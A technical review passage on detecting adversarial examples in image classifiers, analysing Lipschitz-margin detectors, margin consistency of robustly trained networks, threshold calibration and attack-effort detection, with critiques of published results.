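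Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who created CLEVER, adopted BPDA in their reply, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They computed scores for a 121-layer ImageNet network with and without two transformations that mask gradients. For the runner-up label, the average score was 0.142 without any transformation, 0.102 with colours reduced to three bits and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so the transformations no longer made the network look more robust. The researchers added that CLEVER uses the logits, which avoids saturation in the output layer, and that it samples many points, which makes it likely to escape a small region of masked gradients. They stressed that CLEVER is for designers who know how their network processes its input.

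This resolves the staircase example if the user knows about the staircase, but it does not help with masking that nobody has noticed, which was Goodfellow's concern about silent failures. BPDA also measures the slope of a smoother substitute, so the result is not a bound for the deployed network. The same reply extended CLEVER to include curvature, but the largest curvature in the ball must also be estimated from samples, so the extension has the same weakness.

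### A lemma about two margins

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses local slopes in a check meant to run on every input. The check works with existing classifiers without retraining. The detection rates below count successful adversarial examples, and the false-alarm rates count all clean inputs that a detector flags.

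Suppose an attacker moves a clean input x by δ to an adversarial example x̂. Let q be the logit margin, which each input has with respect to its own predicted label, and let L be the network's L2 Lipschitz constant. Then

q(x̂) + q(x) ≤ √2·L·‖δ‖.

The original label's logit exceeds the new label's by at least q(x) at x, and the new label's logit exceeds the original's by at least q(x̂) at x̂. The attack therefore changes the difference between the two logits by at least q(x) + q(x̂), and a perturbation of size ‖δ‖ can change it by at most √2·L·‖δ‖.

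For example, if L = 1 and the attacker can move the input by 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.71. If the input starts with a margin of 0.5, the attacker can reach a margin of at most 0.21 in the wrong class. No attack of this size can change the class of an input with a margin of 0.8.

The lemma would give a good detector if the defender knew q(x), but the defender sees only the submitted input and knows only that the original's margin is not negative. The sound rule is therefore to flag every input with a margin below √2·L·ε, as Zhang and colleagues state.

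### The unexplained gain on SortNet

Dividing both sides of that rule by √2·L gives the ordinary one-pass check, which flags an input if its certified radius is below ε. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (2021), for instance, uses the margin divided by √2 as the certified radius for networks with L = 1. The two rules therefore flag the same inputs when they use the same network and the same constant.

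Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report a large difference between the two rules. They tested both on SortNet, a design from *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) whose Lipschitz constant is 1 by construction. Both rules detected every attack. The table gives the share of clean CIFAR-10 images that each rule flagged.

| ε | Certified radius below ε | Lemma with L = 1 | Lemma at 1.41 times ε (interpolated) |
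|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.0% | 10.5% | about 15% |
| 0.3 | 59.0% | 31.5% | about 48% |
| 0.5 | 86.0% | 58.5% | about 74% |

One likely cause of the difference is the constant. The SortNet paper studies L∞ robustness, for which the certified radius is the margin divided by 2 instead of √2. If the baseline used 2, its threshold would be 1.41 times as high. The last column shows what the lemma's rule would flag at that higher threshold, estimated by interpolating between its published rates. The change would explain roughly half of the difference. Matching the baseline completely would require a threshold about 2.1 times as high in the first row and 1.7 to 1.8 times as high in the others. No single constant fits all the rows, so the two tests must also have differed in some other way.

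If the constant explains the lower false-alarm rate, the threshold may be too low. For example, a network with two logits equal to x₁ and −x₁ has a Lipschitz constant of 1 under the L∞ norm, because neither logit can change by more than the largest change to any input value. Its constant under L2 is larger. At x₁ = 0.09, the margin is 0.18. The rule with √2 and ε = 0.1 has a threshold of 0.14, so it passes this input, although lowering x₁ by 0.1 changes the label. The correct factor for this network is 2, even for L2 attacks. Detecting every attack in a test does not show that the threshold is high enough.

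The other certified baseline, CRM from *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023), flagged 25.2%, 68.0% and 96.0% of clean images at the same radii. CRM is a training method that also computes a separate Lipschitz constant for each pair of labels, so both the networks and the rules differ in this comparison.

The lemma does justify a lower threshold for a narrower guarantee. If a check accepts only margins above half of √2·L·ε, two accepted inputs with different labels have margins summing to more than √2·L·ε, so they are more than ε apart. Such a check catches every attack of size up to ε that starts from an input it would have accepted. This is Leino and colleagues' result that accepted inputs with different labels are 2ε apart, with the radius halved. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks that start from clean inputs the check would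 have refused.

### The attacked neighbour

Ordinary networks have no useful global constant, so Zhang and colleagues estimate one from a single pair of points. Given an input z with predicted label ŷ, the detector runs a ten-step gradient attack within distance ε of z and stops if the label changes. The result is a neighbour z'. The detector measures the margins of both points with respect to ŷ, so q(z') is negative if the attack has changed the label. It then estimates the slope as

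L' = (q(z) − q(z')) / (√2 · max(‖z − z'‖, ε))

and flags z if

q(z) + q(z') ≤ √2·L'·ε.

Here z' stands in for the unknown clean original, and L' for the unknown constant.

The rule is simpler than it looks. Because z' is never more than ε from z, the maximum in the first formula always equals ε. Substituting L' into the second formula turns its right-hand side into q(z) − q(z'). Then q(z) cancels, leaving

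q(z') ≤ 0.

The detector flags an input exactly when its own attack changes the label or produces a tie, so the Lipschitz estimate has no effect on the decision. For example, if the margin starts at 3, the detector passes the input when the attack lowers the margin to 0.5 and flags it when the attack lowers the margin to −1.

This detector is therefore a version of Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack that runs one short attack instead of seven, and it makes the same kinds of error. Apart from exact ties, every clean image it flags is non-robust.

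### The local centroid

The second detector adds another point. Starting from z, it takes ten gradient steps that increase the margin of the predicted label, and calls the endpoint z̃ the local centroid. Let d be the distance from z to z̃. If z is an adversarial example, its clean original and z̃ have different labels, so the lemma applies to them. They are at most d + ε apart, which gives

d ≥ (q(z̃) + q(x)) / (√2·L) − ε.

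The detector is based on the premise that inputs near the decision boundary tend to be far from their centroids. It replaces q(x) with q(z') and L with an estimate from z̃ and z', then flags the input if the resulting inequality holds.

The estimate does not cancel completely here. After substitution, the detector flags z if

d + ε ≥ D · (q(z̃) + q(z')) / (q(z̃) − q(z')),

where D is the distance between z̃ and z', or ε if that is larger. D is never more than d + ε. If the inner attack changes the label, q(z') is negative, the fraction is below 1 and the inequality always holds. The centroid detector therefore flags everything that the neighbour detector flags when both use the same z'.

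The detector can also flag an input when the attack nearly succeeds. Suppose the centroid has a margin of 10 and is 0.9 from the input, ε is 0.1, and the attack lowers the margin to 0.2. The fraction is then 1.04, so the detector flags the input if D is at most 0.96. D is about 0.91 if the attack and the centroid lie in perpendicular directions, so the input is flagged, but it is 1.0 if they lie in exactly opposite directions, so the input passes.

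### Detection and false alarms together

Zhang and colleagues tested both detectors mainly against the Basic Iterative Method, a simple gradient attack. Each cell gives the percentages of attacks detected, clean images flagged and attacks that the researchers call "certified".

| Network and L2 radius | Neighbour detector | Centroid detector |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10, 0.05 | 100 / 15.3 / 63.2 | 100 / 15.6 / 62.4 |
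| VGG16, CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 100 / 29.5 / 76.4 | 100 / 29.9 / 75.0 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 100 / 92.7 / 82.6 | 100 / 93.6 / 78.8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, 0.1 | 99.5 / 9.0 / 20.4 | 99.7 / 9.4 / 63.8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, 0.5 | 99.6 / 34.4 / 38.1 | 99.3 / 32.8 / 80.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, 1.0 | 99.8 / 54.8 / 41.9 | 99.8 / 53.5 / 76.3 |

On ImageNet at the larger radii, the centroid detector flagged slightly fewer clean images than the neighbour detector. This could not happen under the printed rules if both used the same neighbours, so the two detectors presumably ran separate attacks. Results were better on handwritten digits, where both detectors caught every attack at a radius of 1.0 and flagged about 17% of the clean digits.

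The high detection rates are expected because, by the symmetry argument, the original image is a target within ε for the inner attack. The CIFAR-10 false alarms are mostly due to the classifier's lack of robustness. At a radius of 0.5, the neighbour detector's attack changed the label of nearly 93% of clean images, and a perfect robustness check would flag those images too.

The radii are small. An L2 change of 0.1 is enough to change about 650 of the 150,528 colour values in an ImageNet picture by one step out of 255. Under the L∞ norm, the centroid detector flagged 80% of clean CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1.5 steps and 90.5% at two steps. This may be because even a small L∞ radius allows a comparatively large L2 change. Changing every colour value by 1.5 steps gives an L2 change of about 0.33, and at an L2 radius of 0.3 the same detector flagged 75.8%. This explanation is simpler than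 the one Zhang and colleagues give, which is that the slope estimates are looser under L∞.

ContraNet detects attacks by comparing each image with a reconstruction by a separately trained generator. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 0.5, it caught 85% of attacks and flagged 9% of clean images. It has no guarantee, but most systems could use it more easily than a detector that rejects 93% of legitimate images.

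The comparison with A²D, which measures how much effort an attack needs to change an input's label, used ViT-B/16, a transformer for ImageNet.

| L2 radius | Centroid: detected | Centroid: clean flagged | A²D: detected | A²D: clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 3.6% | 89.5% | 11.2% |
| 0.3 | 99.0% | 8.2% | 90.3% | 11.2% |
| 0.5 | 99.0% | 15.4% | 90.3% | 11.2% |
| 1.0 | 99.3% | 26.6% | 93.1% | 11.2% |

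Up to a radius of 0.3, the centroid detector catches more attacks than A²D and flags fewer clean images. At larger radii it still catches more attacks but flags more clean images, so neither is clearly better. A²D's false-alarm rate is the same in every row, which suggests a fixed threshold, whereas the centroid detector is given a new ε for each row. A defender who does not know the size of the attacks would have to choose one ε in advance.

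Some of the other published figures conflict. An appendix paragraph gives the neighbour detector's detection rate on CIFAR-10 as 69% to 96%, but the table in the same appendix gives 98.8% to 100% across four attacks. The discussion gives 35% to 41% as the share of clean images that the fully certified rule flags on SortNet at ε = 0.5, but those are the rates for the two estimated detectors, and the certified rule flagged 58.5%.

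On ImageNet, the neighbour detector took 0.19 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics card, and the centroid detector took 0.42 seconds. Randomized smoothing, which classifies hundreds of noisy copies of each input, took 3.76 seconds. Both detectors are fast enough for moderating uploaded pictures but too slow for a self-driving car's perception, for which Zhang and colleagues put the limit at tens of milliseconds.

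Adversarial training considerably improved the trade-off between catching attacks and flagging clean images. On a VGG16 trained on attacks of radius 0.5, the centroid detector flagged 32.2% of clean images at that radius, down from 93.6% without adversarial training, and still caught 99.6% of attacks. At the smallest radius, 0.05, it caught 99.0% of attacks and flagged 4.0% of clean images. The neighbour detector flagged the same share of clean images but caught only 92.0% of attacks. Marro and Lombardi also found that attacks estimate distances less accurately on adversarially trained networks.

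### Certificates that need the clean original

The "certified" percentages have little in common with a robustness certificate. For the neighbour detector, an adversarial example x̂ counts as certified if L' is at least

L* = (q(x̂) + q(x)) / (√2·‖x̂ − x‖),

the smallest constant that satisfies the lemma for that pair. Computing L* requires the clean original x. The experimenters had it because they had made the attacks themselves, but a deployed system does not. The centroid detector's condition also depends on x. Neither detector can tell its user which of its decisions are certified.

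For an attack of exactly size ε, the neighbour detector's condition simplifies to q(z') ≤ −q(x), so the inner attack must push the wrong label at least as far behind as it was at the original image. Suppose the original image had a margin of 2. The detector flags the example whether the inner attack lowers the margin to −2.5 or only to −1, but the example counts as certified only in the first case.

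Even with the original available, checking the condition would add little to running the detector, because it guarantees only that the detector flags one particular adversarial example. A robustness certificate covers every point in a ball, including attacks that nobody has tried. A certified share of 63.8% therefore does not mean that the detector is guaranteed to stop 63.8% of future attacks, or that 63.8% of clean images are safe from attack.

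Zhang and colleagues raise the share by estimating the slope from several probes and taking the largest value. For the neighbour detector on ImageNet at a radius of 0.1, this increased the share from about 20% to 86.5%, while detection stayed the same and the false-alarm rate rose by one percentage point. They also prove a limit on the error that the estimates introduce, but it requires a global Lipschitz bound, which ordinary networks lack, and they checked it only on SortNet.

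### What the adaptive attack left out

An attacker who knows the detector can design attacks to avoid it. Zhang and colleagues simulated this by searching within ε for the point with the largest margin in a wrong class, using 100 steps of a standard optimiser. By the lemma, a larger wrong-class margin should make an adversarial example harder to flag.

| Network and L2 radius | Label changed | Detected by neighbour / centroid | Changed the label and passed, neighbour / centroid |
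|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, 0.1 | 26.1% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| VGG16, 0.5 | 98.5% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| ImageNet, 0.1 | 14.1% | 87.4% / 99.0% | 1.8% / 0.1% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 46.6% | 94.0% / 98.0% | 2.8% / 0.9% |

The last column is low on ImageNet partly because most attacks did not change the label. At a radius of 0.1, the neighbour detector missed about one in eight of those that did. The certified share fell much further. On VGG16 at that radius, it dropped from 76.4% to 9.0% for the neighbour detector, although the detector still caught every attack. Using several probes raised the share to 98.0%.

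The test also shows that the inner attack misses some non-robust clean images. At a radius of 1.0 on ImageNet, the adaptive attack changed the label of 70.3% of its starting images, so at least that share was non-robust. The neighbour detector flagged only 54.8% of clean images at that radius. The two percentages may cover somewhat different sets of images, but that probably doesn't fully explain the 15.5-point gap.

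The attack's main limitation is that it looks for points with a large margin. The neighbour detector's decision depends only on whether its ten-step search changes the label, so an attacker should look for a wrongly classified point from which that search fails. Such a point could have a modest margin and gradients that lead the search in the wrong direction, as in Goodfellow's staircase. A stronger test would run the detector's search on each candidate and maximise the margin that remains afterwards.

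This would be practical for the attacker Zhang and colleagues assume, who has full access to the network. The search as printed starts from the input itself and uses no randomness, so the attacker can reproduce it exactly. Its steps are also too large for the L2 norm. Each step changes every input value by ε/10, which gives an L2 length of about 5.5ε for 3,072 values. The search then scales the total change back to ε. It therefore tests almost only points at the edge of the ball, and can miss a differently labelled region closer to the input.

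Zhang and colleagues write that an adaptive attacker cannot evade the certificate by changing the method of attack. This holds if the rule uses a valid global Lipschitz constant. With a local estimate, the original image still lies within ε of the adversarial input and has a different label, but the detector catches the attack only if its search finds that image or another point with a different label.

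## The logit margin as a proxy for distance to the decision boundary

The two detectors that Zhang and colleagues built for ordinary networks attack every input before deciding whether to flag it, whereas reading the logit margin takes no extra work. Ngnawé and colleagues asked whether adversarially trained networks rank inputs by margin in roughly the same order as by boundary distance. If a network does, a defender can flag every input whose margin is at or below a fixed threshold, without needing an attack or a Lipschitz constant. This check estimates robustness but does not certify it. In this section, a miss is a non-robust input that the check passes, and a false alarm is a robust input that it flags.

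### Margin consistency

Let d(x) be the boundary distance of an input and q(x) its logit margin. Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if, for every two inputs x₁ and x₂,

d(x₁) ≤ d(x₂) exactly when q(x₁) ≤ q(x₂).

They prove that this property is necessary and sufficient for perfect detection at every ε. Detection is perfect if, for any finite set of inputs, there is a threshold λ such that the non-robust inputs are exactly those with margins of at most λ.

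To see that it is sufficient, fix ε and let λ be the margin of the non-robust input x₀ that lies furthest from the boundary. Every non-robust input is at most as far from the boundary as x₀, so its margin is at most λ and the check flags it. Every robust input is further away than x₀, so its margin is above λ and it passes.

The rule is necessary. Suppose the network breaks it for some pair of inputs, so that x₁ is further from the boundary than x₂ but its margin is no larger. If ε = d(x₂), then x₂ is non-robust and x₁ is robust, but any threshold high enough to flag x₂ also flags x₁.

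A defender who cares about only one ε just needs the margin to separate inputs closer to the boundary than ε from those farther away. Suppose four inputs have boundary distances of 1, 2, 5 and 6 and margins of 0.4, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.8. With ε = 3, a margin threshold of 0.5 separates the first two from the last two, even though the margins give the wrong order within each pair.

Ngnawé and colleagues measure consistency with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Here four of the six pairs agree and two disagree, so τ is only 0.33 even though detection is perfect. A τ of 0.75 means that 87.5% of pairs agree, assuming no ties.

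### Why a small Lipschitz constant is not enough

The one-pass certificates rest on the inequality q(x) ≤ L·d(x), where L is the most that the predicted label's lead can change per unit of distance. This inequality allows an input far from the boundary to have a tiny margin. For example, with L = 1, one input can have distance 0.5 and margin 0.4 while another has distance 2 and margin 0.1. Both satisfy the inequality, but the input with the larger margin is closer to the boundary.

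Margin consistency depends on the margin falling at a similar average rate on the way to the boundary from every input. It doesn't require a small L, since multiplying all the logits by 1,000 makes L 1,000 times larger without changing any ranking.

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest why this might happen. They divide the network into a feature extractor, which turns the input into a list of features, and a final linear layer, which turns the features into logits. The decision boundary between two labels i and j is flat in feature space, and the distance to it is the difference between the two logits divided by ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖, where wᵢ and wⱼ are the labels' rows of weights in that layer. If this divisor is about the same for every pair of labels, the logit margin is proportional to the distance to the boundary in feature space.

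The remaining step, from feature space back to input space, rests on the hypothesis that the extractor acts locally as an isometry, here a map that preserves distances up to a constant factor. The nearest boundary point in input space then corresponds to the nearest one in feature space. The factor must also be similar for all inputs, or the two distances could rank them differently. An extractor usually compresses an image into far fewer numbers than it has colour values, so it can't preserve distances in every direction. Ngnawé and colleagues require it to do so only in directions perpendicular to the boundary.

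The distance in feature space between an image and its nearest known adversarial example correlates with the distance in input space and with the logit margin. The hypothesis predicts these correlations, but it doesn't explain why only some training methods produce such an extractor.

### Thirty-two robust networks

The main experiment covers 19 networks for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, a similar set of small photographs with 100 classes. Most come from RobustBench, a public collection of robustly trained models. For each of the 10,000 test images, Ngnawé and colleagues estimated the L∞ boundary distance with FAB, an attack that searches for the nearest differently labelled point, with no limit on the search distance. They counted an image as non-robust if this estimate was at most 8/255.

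For each network, they then chose the margin threshold that catches 95% of the non-robust images and recorded how many robust images it also flags. The table shows seven of the 32 networks, labeled as in the study. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen non-robust image has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen robust one.

| Network | Accuracy under attack | Kendall's τ | AUROC | Robust images flagged |
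|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD10, CIFAR-10 | 51.1% | 0.82 | 97.9% | 13.3% |
| WA80, CIFAR-10 | 67.3% | 0.74 | 96.8% | 17.6% |
| TR0, CIFAR-10 | 42.2% | 0.74 | 94.6% | 30.9% |
| XU80, CIFAR-10 | 63.9% | 0.43 | 83.3% | 83.4% |
| DI0, CIFAR-10 | 41.4% | 0.28 | 67.5% | 82.6% |
| RA11, CIFAR-100 | 28.9% | 0.85 | 98.0% | 12.4% |
| HE1, CIFAR-100 | 28.4% | 0.74 | 94.4% | 30.4% |

RA11 has the lowest false-alarm rate of all 32 networks, at 12.36%, and XU80 has the highest, at 83.42%. Every network except XU80 and DI0 has a τ of at least 0.68 and a false-alarm rate below 33%.

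The correlation τ is only a rough guide to the false-alarm rate, because it counts many pairs of images that lie on the same side of ε. WA80 and TR0 have the same τ, but TR0 flags nearly twice the share of its robust images.

Suppose WA80 receives 10,000 inputs, of which 3,000 are non-robust. This share is realistic because attacks make the network misclassify about 25% of the test images that it would otherwise classify correctly, and some of the 7.6% that it misclassifies without an attack are also non-robust.

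| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 non-robust inputs | 2,850 | 150 misses |
| 7,000 robust inputs | 1,232 false alarms | 5,768 |

About 70% of the 4,082 flags are correct, and the share of non-robust inputs falls from 30% overall to 2.5% among those that pass the check. At XU80's false positive rate, there would be 5,839 false alarms. Randomly flagging enough inputs to catch 95% of the non-robust ones would produce 6,650 false alarms, so the logit margin is nearly useless on that network at this detection rate.

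The check can flag many images even when its false-alarm rate is low. WA80's published accuracies imply that it would flag 37% to 43% of test images, depending on how many of the misclassified ones are non-robust. The range for RA11 is 39% to 71%, even though its false-alarm rate is lower, because far more of its images are non-robust.

Some of the false alarms come from treating ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ as constant. When Ngnawé and colleagues used the exact distance in feature space instead, the false-alarm rate fell from 17.6% to 14.4% on WA80 and from 30.9% to 25.7% on TR0. It hardly changed on CIFAR-100. On WA80, using the exact distance would remove about 220 of the 1,232 false alarms in the example. Ngnawé and colleagues call the effect negligible and prefer the plain margin because the exact distance can take a second to compute. But the norms ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ depend only on the weights, so a defender could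 compute them once and store them, which would leave nine divisions per CIFAR-10 image.

### The two failures and the pseudo-margin

Ngnawé and colleagues do not explain why XU80 and DI0 rank their inputs so badly. Low robustness can't be the reason, since XU80 withstands attacks better than most of the other networks. Both come from training methods that try to increase the boundary distance directly, which may have changed how the margin relates to it. However, a network trained with the same method as DI0, but for the L2 norm, has a τ of 0.66 and flags 21.9% of its robust images. The method alone therefore doesn't explain the poor ranking, and defenders have to measure the ranking on their own network.

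The features of both networks still contain information about the boundary distance that the logit margin does not reflect. To extract it, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network to predict the distance from the features, and called its output a pseudo-margin. The small network has five layers of 512 neurons. They used 5,000 training images, holding back 1,000 of them for validation, and took the distances found by the FAB attack as targets. The attack runs on those images once, before deployment. After that, a new input needs only the ordinary forward pass and a pass through the small network.

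| Network and score | Kendall's τ | AUROC | Robust images flagged at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DI0, logit margin | 0.28 | 67.5% | 82.56% |
| DI0, pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 88.5% | 51.13% |
| XU80, logit margin | 0.43 | 83.3% | 83.42% |
| XU80, pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 93.7% | 33.00% |

On 7,000 robust inputs, the pseudo-margin reduces XU80's false alarms from 5,839 to 2,310, which is about as good as the plain margin on the weakest of the other 30 networks. The detector would still flag more than half of DI0's robust inputs, so a defender who can choose between networks would do better with one that is already margin-consistent.

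Ngnawé and colleagues also warn that long training might destroy the property. If training continues after the network fits all its training data, the features of each class tend to cluster around their average, an effect called neural collapse. The check depends on differences between inputs of the same class, which complete collapse would remove. In practice the collapse is rarely complete, and how much it weakens the check is an open question.

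### The L2 norm and ImageNet

The results carry over well to ten CIFAR-10 networks trained for L2 robustness. With ε = 0.5, τ ranged from 0.66 to 0.80, and the false-alarm rate at 95% detection ranged from 5.5% to 21.9%.

The results were weaker on ImageNet. On five networks with an L∞ radius of 4/255, τ was between 0.63 and 0.78, and the check flagged between 24.9% and 36.5% of the robust images. The only vision transformer in the group had the highest rate. Ngnawé and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet images, so each of these rates could easily be off by several percentage points.

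For two of the small-image networks, they also varied ε. The margin separated the groups well for ε between 2/255 and 16/255. Outside that range, one of the groups was too small for a useful test.

### Choosing a threshold

On CIFAR-10, the threshold that catches 95% of non-robust images ranges from 1.20 for AD10 to 11.04 for MD0, a network produced by standard adversarial training. A defender therefore has to set the threshold separately for each network, by attacking a sample of inputs and examining the margins of those that turn out to be non-robust.

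The sample size limits how low a miss rate the defender can claim. If the true miss rate is p, the chance that n independent non-robust inputs produce no miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, this falls below 5% at n = 299. So if a threshold catches all 299 non-robust inputs in a fresh sample, the defender can claim with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1%. Factories use the same calculation for pass-fail tests, and Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* approximates the sample size as 3 divided by the rate, which is 300 here.

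| Claim, with 95% confidence | Non-robust inputs needed, with no miss | Inputs to attack if 30% are non-robust |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 5% | 59 | about 200 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 | about 1,000 |
| Miss rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 10,000 |

A single miss in the sample invalidates the claim. To allow for one miss at the 1% level, the defender has to plan for 473 non-robust inputs from the start. Drawing more inputs after a miss until the result is acceptable makes the actual confidence lower than stated.

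The defender can also set the threshold at the largest margin in a sample of 299 non-robust inputs. The arithmetic is the same, because the threshold is too low only if all 299 margins lie below the 99th percentile. Statisticians call such a threshold an upper tolerance bound, which the National Academies' *Testing of Body Armor Materials* (2012) explains as an upper confidence bound on a percentile.

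Such a strict threshold can cause many false alarms. Ngnawé and colleagues report rates only at 95% detection, but we can estimate the rates at higher detection with a simple model. Suppose the margins of robust and non-robust inputs follow normal distributions with equal spread, far enough apart that a threshold detecting 95% of the non-robust inputs also flags 17.6% of the robust ones. Raising detection to 99% increases the false-alarm rate to about 40%. The largest of 299 non-robust margins will typically lie above the 99th percentile, and a threshold there would flag about 60% of the robust inputs. With a larger sample of 3,000 non-robust inputs, the defender can allow 20 misses and still claim a miss rate below 1%, which lowers the false-alarm rate in this model to about 46%.

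Conformal prediction, which sets thresholds from a calibration sample, offers a weaker guarantee but needs fewer inputs. If the defender sets the threshold to the largest margin among 99 non-robust inputs, the miss rate is at most 1% on average over all samples the defender might draw. For any one sample, the miss rate has a 37% chance of exceeding 1%.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, use conformal prediction to set a margin threshold without running any attacks. They apply six mild perturbations, such as a two-degree rotation or JPEG compression, to each of 1,000 calibration images and measure how far the logit vector moves. They multiply the largest movement for each image by √2, as in the one-pass certificates, and set the threshold high enough to cover about 95% of these values. At most 5% of new inputs should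 then have a margin above the threshold and still change label under one of the six perturbations.

In 84 runs, inputs that passed the check although their label could change never exceeded 0.3% of all inputs. But the threshold was so strict that only 23.2% of images passed on average, and only 1.2% of CIFAR-10 images with convolutional networks. The guarantee covers only the six mild changes, not the worst point in a ball. The 5% limit is a share of all inputs, so if only 10% of inputs could change their label, the check could miss half of them and still meet the guarantee.

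These claims hold only for inputs drawn in the same way as the calibration sample. They may fail if a new camera shifts the margins or an attacker chooses the inputs.

Ngnawé and colleagues also calibrate a threshold to estimate a network's accuracy under attack with less computation. They attack 500 random test images, choose the threshold that best reproduces the accuracy under attack on that subset, and then count the correctly classified images in the whole test set whose margin exceeds it. For most networks the estimate was within two percentage points of the accuracy that AutoAttack gives, but it was off by 11 points for XU80 and 15 for DI0. A good estimate is not evidence of a low miss rate, because misses and false alarms offset each other in the count, which would be exactly right even with 300 of each.

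### Distances that come from an attack

All of the miss rates depend on boundary distances estimated with FAB, which, like other heuristic attacks, can overestimate them. If FAB fails to find a point across the boundary within 8/255 of an image, the study counts the image as robust even when such a point exists. Suppose this happens for 100 of 3,000 non-robust images, and all 100 have margins large enough to pass the check. If the check misses 5% of the other 2,900, its measured miss rate is 5%, but its true miss rate is about 8%.

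Ngnawé and colleagues compared the share of correctly classified images with an estimated distance above 8/255 with the accuracy under AutoAttack. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100. This makes large errors in the estimates unlikely, but AutoAttack includes a version of FAB, so the comparison is not fully independent. The comparison could also fail to show whether attacks fail more often on inputs with large margins, which would make the margin agree better with the attack's results than with the true distances.

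Calibration and the pseudo-margin also depend on the attack finding the boundary for enough inputs. Ngnawé and colleagues consider this a reasonable assumption because no current network is perfectly robust, and they suggest adding the Carlini & Wagner attack where FAB fails. They recommend using the margin as a first filter to select inputs for stronger attacks or formal verification.

### Manipulated inputs

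Ngnawé and colleagues measured margin consistency on clean test images and left specially crafted inputs to future research. They did, however, examine the adversarial examples that FAB produced while measuring the distances. Their list of results omits XU80 and DI0, but on every network it includes, 99% of these examples had margins well below the detection threshold. For WA80, the 99th percentile of the margins was 0.70 and the threshold was 2.14.

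This is an easy test, because FAB's examples lie just across the boundary, where the margin is close to zero. An attacker can move further past the boundary, to a point with a larger margin. If the network were margin-consistent for all inputs, the check would still catch that point, since the original image lies within ε of it. To evade the check, the attacker therefore has to find a point where the ranking fails, so that the margin is above the threshold even though the boundary is close. Ngnawé and colleagues didn't search for such points.

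Kalita and Singh attacked 14 normally trained CIFAR-10 networks with PGD and tested whether softmax confidence, the probability the network assigns to its chosen label, separates clean images from attacked ones. Like the logit margin, softmax confidence can be computed from a single forward pass. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a lower value means the attacked images tend to have higher confidence than the clean ones.

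| L∞ radius of the attack | AUROC of softmax confidence |
|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.370 |
| 4/255 | 0.105 |
| 8/255 | 0.023 |

At the largest radius, the attacked image had the higher confidence in about 98% of pairs. But by the symmetry argument, every successfully attacked image lies within ε of the boundary. On these networks, high confidence is therefore not evidence that a manipulated input is far from the boundary.

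The margin is more informative about mild, random changes. Kalita and Singh found that under their six changes, ordinary networks mostly changed the labels of images with small margins. A defender who tests an ordinary network only with slight noise or compression could therefore wrongly conclude that the margin also ranks inputs by distance to the nearest adversarial example.

### Later uses of the idea

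No independent team appears to have repeated the comparison between margins and input distances. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies margin consistency to 143 microscope slides of lung cancer, using small margins to identify fragile diagnoses and to give those slides more weight in training. Its Kendall correlations, 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation, measure how well the features agree with the logits. With a linear final layer, those two are closely related regardless of distance in the input space, so the correlations do not confirm the original finding, even though they look comparable to those for CIFAR-10.

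*RAT* (2025) uses fast estimates of the boundary distance itself as a measure of confidence to find misclassified inputs. Ngnawé and colleagues caution against interpreting their own score this way. An input near the boundary may be on either side of it, so a decision with a small margin is fragile but may still be correct.

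## Attack effort as a warning sign

Some detectors measure how much work a standard attack needs to change the input's label, without using a confidence score or a fixed ε. Many attacks stop as soon as they cross the decision boundary, so a second attack can usually change the label again within a few steps. A clean image tends to take longer. In this section, a miss is an adversarial example that the detector accepts, and a false alarm is any clean input that it flags, even one close to the boundary.

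*Attack as Defense* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents A²D, a detector based on this idea. A longer journal version, *Attack as Detection* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024), adds experiments and extends the method to other kinds of abnormal input.

They first compared the CLEVER scores of clean and adversarial inputs. On 100 handwritten digits, the average score was 3.56 for the clean images, 0.11 for FGSM's adversarial examples and 0.0004 for Carlini & Wagner's (C&W). The size of this gap is uncertain, because the journal version repeats the measurement on a newly trained digit network and gives 0.0069 for clean images and 0.0031 for FGSM. The ratio of clean to FGSM scores therefore falls from 33 to about two, and neither version explains the change.

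CLEVER took about 450 seconds per digit and 1,150 seconds per CIFAR-10 photograph on one graphics card. A²D replaces the CLEVER score with the number of steps an attack needs to succeed.

### Choosing the attacks and fitting the threshold

Zhao and colleagues tried eight attacks as measuring tools. FGSM was useless because it always takes one step. C&W's effort varied unpredictably, since it keeps searching for smaller perturbations after it has succeeded, and a method called Local Search Attack failed too often. They kept four:

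- the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), which takes small gradient steps under the L∞ norm
- BIM2, the same attack under the L2 norm
- JSMA, which changes the most influential pixels one at a time
- DBA, which sees only the network's labels and needs no gradients

The attacks have to stop once they succeed, or every input would take the same number of steps. For the 2021 measurements, the researchers also raised the limit for BIM and BIM2 from 10 steps to 500 so that robust inputs could reach higher step counts. They counted steps instead of seconds because running time depends on the hardware and on what else the computer is running.

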